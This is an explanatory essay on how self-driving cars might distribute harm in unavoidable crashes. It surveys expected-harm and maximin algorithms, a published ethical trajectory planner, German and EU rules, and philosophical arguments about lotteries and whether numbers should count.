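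Some cars learn to drive instead of applying a cost function that engineers wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible over time. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the important moral choices are in these rewards. If a developer subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and 10,000 points for hitting a pedestrian, the program will learn to save a second whenever this adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone. A fleet that made a million trips a month and took that risk once per trip would hit about 100 pedestrians a month, so the penalty would have to be far larger.

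### Goodall and the helmet problem

Goodall argues that some decisions before a crash are moral decisions, even though they look like calculations. In one of the examples, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back but probably leads to a severe one. A simple planner would compare them with this formula:

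expected severity of a trajectory = Σ (severity of outcome × probability of that outcome on that trajectory)

Suppose a moderate crash has a severity of 5, a severe one has a severity of 8, and the bus has a 0.8 chance of staying where it is. Driving off the bridge then scores 8, hitting the bus 5 and squeezing past 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the car hits the bus. If severe crashes score 6 instead, squeezing past scores 4.8 and is the best choice. Goodall considers estimating the probabilities the hardest part technically and assigning the severities the hardest part morally, because someone has to put deaths, injuries and damage on one scale. The number of people on the bus may also matter.

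Even with an agreed scale for measuring harm, minimising it can create problems. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and the crash would kill a rider with a helmet 30% of the time and a rider without one 50% of the time. A car that minimises expected harm will always hit the rider with the helmet. Goodall points out that this penalises people for paying for their own safety. A car following the same rule would also steer towards vehicles with better safety ratings. Goodall also cites crash statistics in which a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could recognise faces and minimised deaths would therefore tend to steer towards young men.

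The obvious remedy is to keep information about helmets out of the calculation. Some writers would have the car draw lots between the riders. In this example, a car that hit each rider equally often would kill someone 40% of the time instead of 30%. The better reason to accept the extra deaths is that it is unfair to make someone a target for having taken care. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could also accept them if targeting helmets would discourage people from wearing them, but these crashes are so rare that few riders would change their habits.

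Goodall proposes starting with rules that most people accept, such as preferring injuries to deaths and protecting vulnerable road users first. Where the rules give no answer, the car should brake and evade. Later, a neural network could learn from people's ratings of real and simulated crashes, within limits set by the rules. In the last phase, the system would explain its decisions in ordinary language. The first set of rules doesn't settle the helmet case. If the rider without a helmet counts as more vulnerable, protecting the vulnerable means hitting the rider who wears one.

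### The smallest total or the smallest worst risk

Least expected harm is one rule among several. Suppose a car has two options that affect four people:

| Option | First person's chance of death | Each of the other three | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If pᵢ is person i's chance of death, least expected harm chooses the option with the smallest Σ pᵢ, which is A. Maximin chooses the option whose worst-off person fares best, meaning the one with the smallest max pᵢ, which is B. In a hundred such crashes, A would kill about 50 people and B about 80. The case for B is that nobody has to bear a much greater risk than the others for their benefit.

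The philosopher Derek Leben proposed the best-known maximin rule for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It relies on Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it, and argued that they would use maximin. Leben applies this to each person's probability of surviving a crash. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a detailed summary of the proposal, gives these steps:

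1. For each action, find the lowest survival probability that anyone would have.
2. Choose the action for which this lowest probability is highest.
3. If actions tie, mask the tied values and compare the next-lowest ones.
4. If the actions still tie when nothing is left to compare, choose at random.

In the summary's example, a car can either brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 0.05 chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger with a 0.01 chance. Anyone the car does not hit has a 0.99 chance. The car hits the pedestrians because the lowest chance of survival is then 0.05 rather than 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 3.81, compared with 1.03 if it swerved. If the pedestrians each had a 0.01 chance and the passenger 0.05, the car would swerve.

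In the two-against-one case, the result depends on how the program handles ties for the lowest survival probability. The probabilities are 0, 0 and 1 if the car stays on course and 0, 1 and 1 if it swerves. If the program removes one zero from each list, a method economists call leximin, the next-lowest values are 0 and 1, so the car swerves. If the program removes every zero, only ones remain in both lists, so the car chooses at random. In the one-against-one case, the car chooses at random under both methods.

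Among other objections, Geoff Keeling has argued that Leben's algorithm gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. A difference of 0.001 in one person's chance of survival can outweigh large differences for any number of others. Real sensors would hardly ever produce exact ties, so measurement errors that small could decide who is hit.

Keeling also doubts that self-interested people behind the veil would choose this rule. Rawls's argument concerns primary goods, the things that anyone would want whatever their plans. Survival is a primary good, but a probability of survival is only a chance of getting that good, and it is not obvious that people should treat the two the same way. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the four people in the table would face a 0.125 risk of dying under option A and a 0.2 risk under option B, so a person who only wanted to live would choose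 A. This seems to refute the claim that self-interest leads to maximin, although someone could still defend B as fairer.

Keeling (2019) adds a practical objection in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. A car may not know how many people are in danger, so it cannot be sure of each person's chance of survival.

Another complaint is that the rule could reward people for taking fewer precautions, because it protects whoever is most likely to die. Leben replies that such crashes are too rare to make this worthwhile. As for the extra deaths, Leben says that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but some results are worse than others, and nearly three extra expected deaths is a lot to accept for raising the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 5%.

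Another approach inspired by Rawls is to spread the expected harm as equally as possible among everyone involved. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) proposes this but requires the car to obey the traffic code when choosing among harmful options. It also suggests basing a danger threshold on the probability of severe injury. Spreading harm equally favours option B. In the two-against-one case, though, if swerving meant mounting the pavement, the car would have to stay on course to obey the traffic code, and two people would die.

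### A planner that combines the principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines several of these rules in working software, for ordinary driving as well as crashes. Poszler says in a press release on Presseportal that relying on traditional ethical theories alone had led to a dead end, because many traffic situations leave no option that respects every principle.

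They define a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from American crash records. It estimates the probability of an injury of at least level 3 on a six-level medical scale. The main input is the sudden change in speed that each party undergoes. For party A in a collision with party B, it is

Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

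where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If an 1,800 kg car at 50 km/h hits an 80 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. The harm score is then

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The three constants come from the crash data, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The model has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

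The planner works in four steps:

1. It generates trajectories and calculates every road user's risk on each, using the highest risk at any moment along the way.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. One that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if nothing better is available.
3. It calculates the cost of each trajectory in the best available level. Normally this covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no trajectory is fully valid, only risk counts.
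4. It follows the cheapest trajectory for one time step and then plans again.

Besides the maximum acceptable risk, there are four principles, which the planner combines in the cost of risk:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B, the Bayes term, is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between each pair of them.
- J_M, the maximin term, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
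- J_R, the responsibility term, reduces the weight of risks to people who helped to create the danger.

The w's are weights that somebody has to choose. Suppose the planner is deciding between options A and B above, death counts as a harm of 1 and nobody is to blame. The average risk is 0.125 under A and 0.2 under B. The equality term is 0.25 under A, because three of the six pairs differ by 0.5, and zero under B. The maximin term is 1 for both, since someone could die either way. If every weight is 1, the total is 1.375 for A and 1.2 for B, so the planner picks B, which has the lower total. It would pick A only if the Bayes weight were more than 3⅓ times the equality weight.

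The equality term can also favour an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose a third option gave all four people a 0.5 chance of death. With equal weights, the planner would still rank A above this option, but if the equality weight were more than one and a half times the Bayes weight, it would choose the third option.

The maximin term has a different weakness, which the economist John Harsanyi identified in Rawls's theory in 1975. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The flight might crash, so someone following maximin would take the dull job. The planner's maximin term similarly weights a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible collision as heavily as a near-certain one. The other terms and the limit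 on acceptable risk partly compensate for this.

The responsibility term reflects a widely shared moral view. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* describes three students who race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can only hit them or steer towards Sven, who is walking along the footpath. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to endanger Sven, even though that would put fewer people at risk, because the students created the danger. They don't deserve to die, but it is fairer for them to bear the risk than for Sven to bear it. By the same reasoning, a car should by default put more of the risk on its user than on innocent outsiders, since the user chose to bring a dangerous machine onto the road.

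Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility for breaking traffic rules, for driving a heavy vehicle and for having had room to act differently, as a driver who rear-ends another car usually has. They intend that the discount for responsibility should never make it attractive to endanger someone for no benefit. The formula as printed does not ensure this, because it averages the Bayes term over all road users but does not average the responsibility term. With four road users and a responsibility score of 0.5, raising the responsible person's risk would lower the combined penalty from these two terms. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users would correct this.

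Judging who is responsible is harder. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing for their life. Kauppinen thinks people are better than machines at such quick judgments, and sees this as a reason to limit automated driving where cars mix with people.

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They gave all the principles equal weight except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

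Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner produced much lower risks than the selfish one for other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk was similar. Harm in simulated accidents largely followed the same pattern, though total harm to all other road users was about the same under both planners. This comparison of harm is based on few accidents.

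The simulation shows that software can protect pedestrians better while adding little risk for the car's occupants. It cannot show which weights are right, and the researchers leave that to public agreement. Their planner also doesn't fully avoid the helmet problem. It doesn't factor in helmets, but people in a heavier vehicle undergo a smaller change in speed in a collision. An empty car that had to hit one of two otherwise similar vehicles would therefore tend to hit the heavier one, whose owner may have bought it for safety.

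### Are trolley cases relevant?

Critics say that two-option dilemmas have little to do with how a car's software distributes harm. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice could usually avoid the dilemma, while a car too fast to avoid it would have too little control to choose. Keeling accepts for the sake of argument that such cases never occur, but replies that they can still test a moral claim, such as the claim that avoiding harm is all that matters. In one example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could brake and let this happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person to save the rest. If braking is permissible, something besides the amount of harm must matter, such as the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

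Keeling gives a similar reply to Nyholm and Smids's objection that real crashes involve risk. A car that weighs outcomes by their probabilities still needs a value for each outcome, and Keeling argues that trolley cases help to settle those values. He is right about questions such as whether killing is worse than letting die. But options A and B differ in how they spread risk among people before anyone is hurt, and we cannot determine whether that difference matters from cases whose outcomes are certain.

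Himmelreich also objects that people disagree about morality, so society needs a political compromise. In a book reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair likewise say that the public has to decide whom cars should save. Keeling agrees that a policy needs broad acceptance, but points out that a majority could accept an immoral one. Surveys such as the Moral Machine can therefore inform the decision without settling it.

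The strongest objection is that collision algorithms such as Leben's apply an explicit rule to a list of people and probabilities, whereas much of a modern car's behaviour comes from neural networks. Keeling concedes that this objection is decisive against these algorithms. Trolley cases can still help us find what makes an action right, and designers can take that into account without programming it as a procedure. An example is Frances Kamm's principle that killing one person may be permissible if the same event saves more people, but not if the death is merely a means to saving them.

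In a system that learns end to end, a single network turns sensor readings into driving commands, or into a path for the car to follow. It may contain no separate harm estimate for engineers to reweight. Roff adds that developers would have to train such a system on hundreds or thousands of simulated trolley cases, after deciding which answer was right. In one experiment that Roff cites, a drone crashed more than 11,500 times while learning to navigate. A network trained mainly on human driving would have very few examples of unavoidable crashes to learn from, and might copy drivers' instinct to save themselves. Goodall warns that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its cars' passengers in a network, where outsiders might find it only by studying crash trends over a long period.

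This is a good reason to give up on writing trolley solutions into such cars, but trolley cases are still useful for testing them. An inspector could run the helmet case a thousand times in a simulator, then move the helmet to the other rider and repeat the runs. If the car hits the rider with the helmet more often in both sets of runs, the network is responding to the helmet, whether or not its developers intended it to. The inspector would still need a moral view to decide whether this was a fault.

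### Programming a machine to do what a person may not

In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) argue that programming a machine to behave in a certain way can be permissible even when carrying out the behaviour by hand would be wrong, because the programmer is giving the machine a disposition. They therefore reject the natural assumption that a car should do whatever an impartial person in its place ought to do, which they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis.

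Programming a machine to do something can be permissible even when it would be wrong for a person to order the same act, partly because other people can learn about the program. Francis and Karhu imagine police robots that respond to any kidnapping with lethal force, killing hostages and kidnappers alike. If everyone knew this, there might be no kidnappings, so installing the program could be permissible, even though it would still be wrong for an officer to order such an attack during a real kidnapping.

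Their second reason bears more directly on cars. Three unconscious patients have a disease that will soon develop into one of three forms, each equally likely. Each form is harmless to a different patient and kills the other two. A drug would cure those two but kill the one who would have survived. Once doctors know which patient is safe, giving the drug means killing a healthy person to save two, and most people think that is wrong. But if an engineer must program a medical robot before anyone knows this, having it give the drug reduces every patient's risk of death from two thirds to one third. Francis and Karhu think the engineer may program the robot to give the drug.

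An objector could say the engineer already knows that giving the drug will be wrong whichever form the disease takes, and so should not arrange for it. Francis and Karhu answer by splitting the drug into three, each affecting only one patient. Giving the first patient a drug that halves the risk of death is clearly permissible, like a dangerous operation for a more dangerous cancer. The same is true of the second and third patients, and giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the original one.

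The philosopher Johann Frick holds that every stage of a procedure, including those a machine carries out, must be justifiable to each person at the time. Francis and Karhu reply that only human actions need justifying, and that no person acts when the robot gives the drug. This reply is less convincing than the argument from the three separate drugs, because the engineer foresees and arranges that stage.

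Another difficulty is that someone who could still stop the robot once the healthy patient was known would apparently have to do so. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to cases where nobody can intervene. A driverless car with failed brakes is such a case, since the crash is over in seconds.

Their argument supports swerving in the two-against-one case even if it would be wrong for a human driver to steer into a bystander. Before the crash, someone equally likely to be any of the three pedestrians has a two-thirds chance of dying if the car's policy is to stay on course, and a one-third chance if it is to swerve. But real people aren't equally likely to be in each position. A newspaper seller who stands at the kerb all day and seldom crosses the road would be safer if cars stayed on course.

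Francis and Karhu claim only that a policy has something in its favour if it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Others have shown why this cannot be enough to justify it. Having machines kill a few randomly chosen healthy people and use their organs to save many others might be in everyone's interest beforehand, but most people would find it abhorrent.

### The law and the developers

According to Goodall, no American law on automated vehicles in 2014 dealt with how a computer should behave before a crash. Germany was among the first countries to address the question. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry issued 20 rules for automated driving. The rules give protecting people priority over protecting animals and property in an unavoidable accident. They prohibit distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also rejected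 offsetting victims against one another, but said that programming cars in general to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In its view, a genuine dilemma between one life and another depends too much on the situation for any standard rule.

These positions reflect German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, because the law treated the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others.

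Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving made some of the commission's rules binding. It requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm, with human life given the highest priority. If the car would endanger human life whichever way it goes, the system must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban and also prohibit prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside it.

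Neither law specifies what the car should do in the two-against-one case. The duty to reduce harm seems to favour swerving, and counting people does not involve their personal characteristics, but the commission's objection to offsetting victims counts against it. In the one-against-one case, a car that always stayed on course and a car that chose at random would both satisfy the ban. A helmet may not count as a personal characteristic, so German law may permit the car to hit the rider who wears one.

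Developers have given few details of their policies. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz safety manager, Christoph von Hugo, told *Car and Driver* that if a car can be sure of saving one person, it should save that one, which many readers took to mean the passenger. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) reports that the company later retracted this, saying German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another. Taken literally, that would rule out any deliberate choice in the two-against-one case, even though the car will still hit someone.

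The same year, Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, said that the answer to such dilemmas is almost always to brake hard. That is sensible in most emergencies, but it doesn't help when the brakes have failed.

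## When drawing lots is fair

The German and European rules forbid a car to choose its victims by their personal characteristics, but leave open how it should choose instead. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why a further rule is necessary. Impartiality, which means giving no weight to personal characteristics, rules out some ways of deciding but doesn't determine what the car should do. In the one-against-one case, a car that always stayed on course would be impartial, because it would kill whoever was in front. So would a car that always veered left, or one that alternated between staying on course and swerving. But none of these rules gives the two pedestrians an equal chance of surviving the crash they are actually in. A lottery does, and its defenders think people with equal claims to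 survive should get that chance.

### Victims and targets

Lin gives another reason to avoid choosing by people's features. A car programmed to limit injuries would steer towards vehicles with good safety ratings, such as Volvos. In a 2014 remark that appears in Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*, Lin compares such a program to "a targeting algorithm, similar to those for military weapons systems". In both cases somebody decides in advance what kind of object to hit. Volvo owners would face extra risk in every such crash, although they have done nothing wrong.

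The comparison is a little unfair to carmakers, who don't want their cars to hit anyone. But Lin's complaint about the burden on Volvo owners holds whatever the makers intend. A lottery would address it because, although the car would still steer at somebody, it would be no more likely to hit a person because of what they drive or wear.

It is less clear that a car which counts people is targeting anyone. Being outnumbered in a crash isn't a personal trait, though counting would put someone who usually walks alone at more risk than someone who usually walks with friends. Lin's argument is strong against choosing by age or make of car. Whether a car should also ignore numbers is a separate question, and the main argument that it should comes from outside the literature on cars.

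### Taurek's coin

The philosopher John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, borrowed a case from Foot. Someone owns a supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think the owner ought to save the five unless there is some special reason not to. Taurek denied this, roughly as follows:

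1. If the drug belonged to David, he could take it himself without wronging the other five.
2. If David may put his own life first, another owner who is fond of David may do the same for him, unless that owner has promised the drug to the others or has some similar obligation to them.
3. A real duty to save the five would not disappear just because the owner happened to like David.
4. So the owner has no such duty, even when all six are strangers.

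Taurek imagined having to choose between saving one stranger and saving five others, and asked, "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" He would toss a coin, even if there were fifty people on one side and one on the other. He presented this as what he would do, and did not argue that everyone must do the same.

The argument depends on the view that different people's losses do not add up to a greater loss. If we tell David that five deaths are worse than one, he can reply, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five, like David, stands to lose one life, and nobody stands to lose five. In the same way, many people's mild headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would rescue five rather than one because he would add up their value to him, but he refused to think about people in this way.

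Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, attacked Taurek's second step, from what David may do to what others may do. Taurek accepted that a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life, since the first stranger would be allowed to keep the arm. Parfit asked whether the bystander differs from the person whose arm it is. One obvious difference is that the bystander will keep both arms either way. We often let people avoid a great sacrifice of their own without letting others avoid it on their behalf, so this step needs more support than Taurek gave it.

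The argument is weaker still when we apply it to cars. The owner of the drug can say that letting the five die violates nobody's rights, because none of them had a claim to the drug. We can't say the same when a car runs over two pedestrians. That case is closer to Foot's tram driver, who should do the least injury possible. Taurek also made an exception for special obligations, giving the example of an army doctor who ought to give the drug to five soldiers rather than to a foreign friend. A company that puts cars on public roads surely has obligations to everyone who uses those roads.

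Taurek also allowed for agreements. Course notes from Pomona College describe his example of islanders who have bought a rescue boat together. If they agreed beforehand to send it to the larger group, the captain has a reason to go there. Otherwise, he should toss a coin. A town could adopt the same policy for driverless cars. Someone who agrees with Taurek that losses don't add up could still accept swerving in the two-against-one case if the people at risk had agreed to it.

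### Broome on equal claims

John Broome gives a better account of why chance is fair, because it also makes sense to people who think two deaths are worse than one. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) argues that utilitarianism cannot adequately explain why random selection is fair. A utilitarian can point to useful side effects, such as preventing favouritism. But if two equally sick patients need the same kidney, a draw seems fair even when the doctor is completely honest.

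Broome argues that fairness concerns claims, which are reasons to give a person something because it is owed to them. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts. Nobody can divide a kidney or a car's path into equal shares, but a lottery can give everyone an equal chance, which Broome treats as a partial, second-best satisfaction of the claim.

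On this view, fairness depends only on how people do compared with one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's conclusion that fairness is perfectly achieved even if every candidate gets nothing. A car that killed both pedestrians in the one-against-one case would therefore be perfectly fair to them. Since nobody wants that, we have to weigh fairness against other considerations, above all the good of people staying alive.

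Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, weighs fairness against the greater good in a case where we can save either five people or one. He thinks that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five without a toss because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. When the choice is between one person and another, tossing a coin doesn't reduce the number of people saved, so even a small concern for fairness is enough to justify it.

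The two-against-one case is harder to decide, because tossing a coin would add only half a death on average. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that numbers matter but that the value of an equal chance can outweigh a small difference, as between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001. A coin toss would also add half a death on average there. But saving the larger group without a toss would deny a million people any chance of survival, whereas swerving the car would deny one person that chance. If fairness matters more when more people would lose their chance, a coin toss could be right in Lawlor's case and wrong for the car.

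### A wheel with a segment for each person

Taurek's coin gives the same odds even if a second pedestrian joins the first on the crossing, so the car acts as if the second one were not there. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon think that this fails to take the extra person seriously. In their view, one pedestrian on the crossing balances the one at the side, and the other pedestrian on the crossing then breaks the tie in favour of swerving.

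Jens Timmermann's *The individualist lottery* (2004) gives the extra person some influence without letting the larger group win automatically. The lottery works like a wheel of fortune with an equal segment for each person. In the two-against-one case, it has segments for Ann and Bob, who are on the crossing, and Cem, who is at the side. If the wheel stops at Ann, the car must swerve to spare her, which also spares Bob. If it stops at Bob, the car also swerves, and if it stops at Cem, the car stays on course. Each person has a one-third chance of being picked, but Ann and Bob each have a two-thirds chance of surviving because each is also spared if the other is picked.

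These are the same odds as in a weighted lottery, which gives a larger group a proportionally larger chance. The two methods can differ when the groups overlap. Suppose the car can spare only Ann, both Ann and Bob, or only Cem. A lottery weighted by the number of people spared would choose the first option a quarter of the time and kill Bob for no reason. Timmermann's wheel avoids this, because when Ann wins the car can choose the option that also spares Bob.

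In *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011), Robert Huseby argues that the wheel loses its appeal once we set aside its better results, and that people who reject consequentialism should toss a coin if they must use one or the other. Cem could complain that his chance of survival fell from a half to a third when Bob joined Ann on the crossing, and a person who thinks that numbers don't matter will find it hard to tell him why.

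Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, supports weighted lotteries partly because they are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. The argument combines a concern for fairness with a refusal to waste lives, but Pareto-optimality still allows many sets of odds, since any increase in Cem's chance reduces Ann's and Bob's.

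### Four uses of chance

Engineers could use a random number in four different ways:

- *An equal lottery between options* gives staying and swerving the same probability, however many people are in each path.
- *A weighted lottery* makes the probability of sparing a group proportional to its size.
- *A lottery only to break ties* applies when everything the car is supposed to consider, such as deaths, injuries and responsibility, leaves the options equal.
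- *A lottery among the options that cost fewest lives* first discards every option that kills more people than necessary, and then draws from the rest.

In the two-against-one case, an equal lottery leads to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 expected deaths. A weighted lottery spares the pair with probability 2/3, so it leads to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 expected deaths. The table gives the expected deaths for each rule, assuming that the car would kill everyone in its path and that the tie-breaking rule considers only deaths.

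| Rule | One against one | Two against one | Five against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal lottery | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| Lottery only to break ties | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery among the options that cost fewest lives | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Expected deaths under the equal lottery rise steadily as the group on course grows, reaching 25.5 with fifty against one. The weighted lottery leads to 2n/(n + 1) expected deaths when n people are on course and one is at the side. This is always less than 2, so the weighted lottery adds less than one expected death compared with swerving. However, it gives the person at the side only a small chance of survival: one in three against two people, one in six against five and one in 51 against fifty.

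The two rules at the bottom of the table give the same results in these cases but can give different results in others. Suppose each option kills one person and one of them also breaks a cyclist's leg. A car that draws lots only to break ties would avoid breaking the leg, while a car that counts only deaths would include both options in the draw.

Excluding the deadlier options from the draw can be better for everyone at risk. In Lin's example of the girl and the grandmother, the car can swerve towards either of them, but if it goes straight on it kills both. Paulo and colleagues describe a similar case with a mother and her child. If the car drew from all three options, each person would have a one in three chance of surviving, and the expected number of deaths would be 4/3. If it draws only between left and right, each has a one in two chance and exactly one person dies, so even Taurek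 has no reason to include going straight on.

A feature such as age should not be used only to break ties before turning to a random number. If age is a good reason to spare someone, the car should consider it from the start, and equal risks do not make a bad reason better. In practice, two risk estimates will almost never be exactly equal, so someone has to decide how close they must be to count as a tie.

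### Why expected value never favours a lottery

A machine that maximises expected value will never do better by drawing lots. Let q be the probability that the car swerves, and let V stand for the value of an outcome. Then

expected value = q × V(swerve) + (1 − q) × V(stay) = V(stay) + q × (V(swerve) − V(stay))

The expected value is linear in q, so the best choice is q = 1 if swerving is better and q = 0 if staying is better. If the two outcomes are equally good, every probability gives the same expected value. In the two-against-one case, with each death counting as −1, the expected value is −2 + q, so the car should always swerve. In the one-against-one case, it is −1 whatever q is, so a lottery is allowed but has no advantage.

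The result assumes that the odds do not affect anything else. If reckless drivers learned that a car always gave way to them, for example, a less predictable program might prevent some crashes. That would be a reason to make the program unpredictable, but it has nothing to do with fairness to the people in a crash.

The economist Peter Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that this way of thinking ignores fair chances. He was criticizing Harsanyi's attempt to derive utilitarianism from the theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, illustrates the objection with one kidney and two patients. For each patient, getting the kidney is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0.

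| Policy | First patient | Second patient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it to the second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sums are equal, so a utilitarian like Harsanyi must be indifferent between the three policies. Yet most of us would think worse of a doctor who simply picked the first patient. The second patient has missed what Diamond calls a "fair shake".

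*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even a very weak concern for fair chances contradicts the independence axiom of standard decision theory. Under this axiom, an option that is at least as good as another remains so when we mix both with the same third option at the same odds. The axiom therefore implies that someone who is indifferent between the two patients must also be indifferent between choosing one directly and tossing a coin.

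Broome answers by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw differs from losing because a doctor picked somebody else, so a utilitarian can value the two outcomes differently. Suppose the fairness of an equal lottery is worth f lives. In the one-against-one case, a lottery is then better than a fixed choice if f is greater than 0. In the two-against-one case, it is better than swerving only if f is greater than 0.5, and with five against one only if f is greater than 2. People who want to toss a coin in the two-against-one case therefore have to say that its fairness is worth more than half a life.

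Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, agree that outcomes need careful description, but doubt that redescribing them is enough. They explore the possibility that chances are valuable in their own right. If a half chance of survival is worth 0.6 of a life to each person, tossing a coin in the one-against-one case is worth 1.2 and a fixed choice is worth 1. In the two-against-one case, the coin is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and swerving is worth 2. The coin would be better there only if a half chance were worth more than two thirds of a life. On both ways of valuing fairness, a lottery is therefore much easier to justify when the numbers are equal.

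Another objection to Diamond is that his reasoning seems to require endless coin tosses. If the first patient wins the toss, the doctor is again about to give that patient the kidney, so perhaps the doctor should toss again. The natural reply is that the second patient has already had a chance. The problem is a practical one for a car, because its planner produces a new path many times a second. If it drew lots again each time, the car could start to swerve, then straighten up, and might hit everyone, so the software has to draw once and keep to the result.

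### Maximin before the draw

An ethical theory can itself require a lottery. Leben applied maximin to people's chances of surviving each manoeuvre, but we can also apply it to their chances before lots are drawn. If the car swerves with probability q, each person on course survives with probability q and the person at the side survives with probability 1 − q. The lowest chance of survival is the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is highest when q is one half.

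This calculation does not depend on the number of people, so maximin prescribes an equal lottery in both the one-against-one and the two-against-one case. It would do the same with fifty against one, as would Taurek. Leximin, its tie-breaking version, gives the same answer here because no other value of q does as well for the worst-off. But if leximin were applied to each manoeuvre separately, as in Leben's algorithm, it would make the car swerve in the two-against-one case. An engineer who wants to use maximin must therefore decide whether to apply it before or after the draw.

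The two cases are special because the car kills whoever it hits. In the helmet case, the motorcyclist with a helmet would die 30% of the time if hit, and the one without would die 50% of the time, so an equal draw gives them unequal risks of death. To equalise those risks, the car would have to hit the rider with the helmet 62.5% of the time.

A rule of equal chances can also be wasteful. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, reads Taurek as relying on the principle that everyone should get the highest equal chance of survival. Suppose one manoeuvre gives three pedestrians a 50% chance each, while another is certain to save two of them and gives the third a 50% chance. The principle selects the first manoeuvre, although the second is better for two people and worse for nobody. Leximin selects the second. Bradley rejects the principle and concludes that we should save the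 greater number.

### Is the road already a lottery?

Nobody chooses to be in front of a car whose brakes are about to fail. If luck has already decided who is in the car's path and who is to the side, it isn't obvious that drawing lots makes the outcome any fairer. If one person is at risk either way, a car that always stayed on course might be just as fair as one that drew lots.

This objection also strengthens the argument for swerving in the two-against-one case. Swerving gives someone who is equally likely to be any of the three pedestrians a one-third risk of death, the figure Francis and Karhu's argument relied on. That risk rises to four ninths with a weighted lottery and a half with an equal lottery. If luck has already given everyone the same chance of each position, swerving is both fair and better for all of them.

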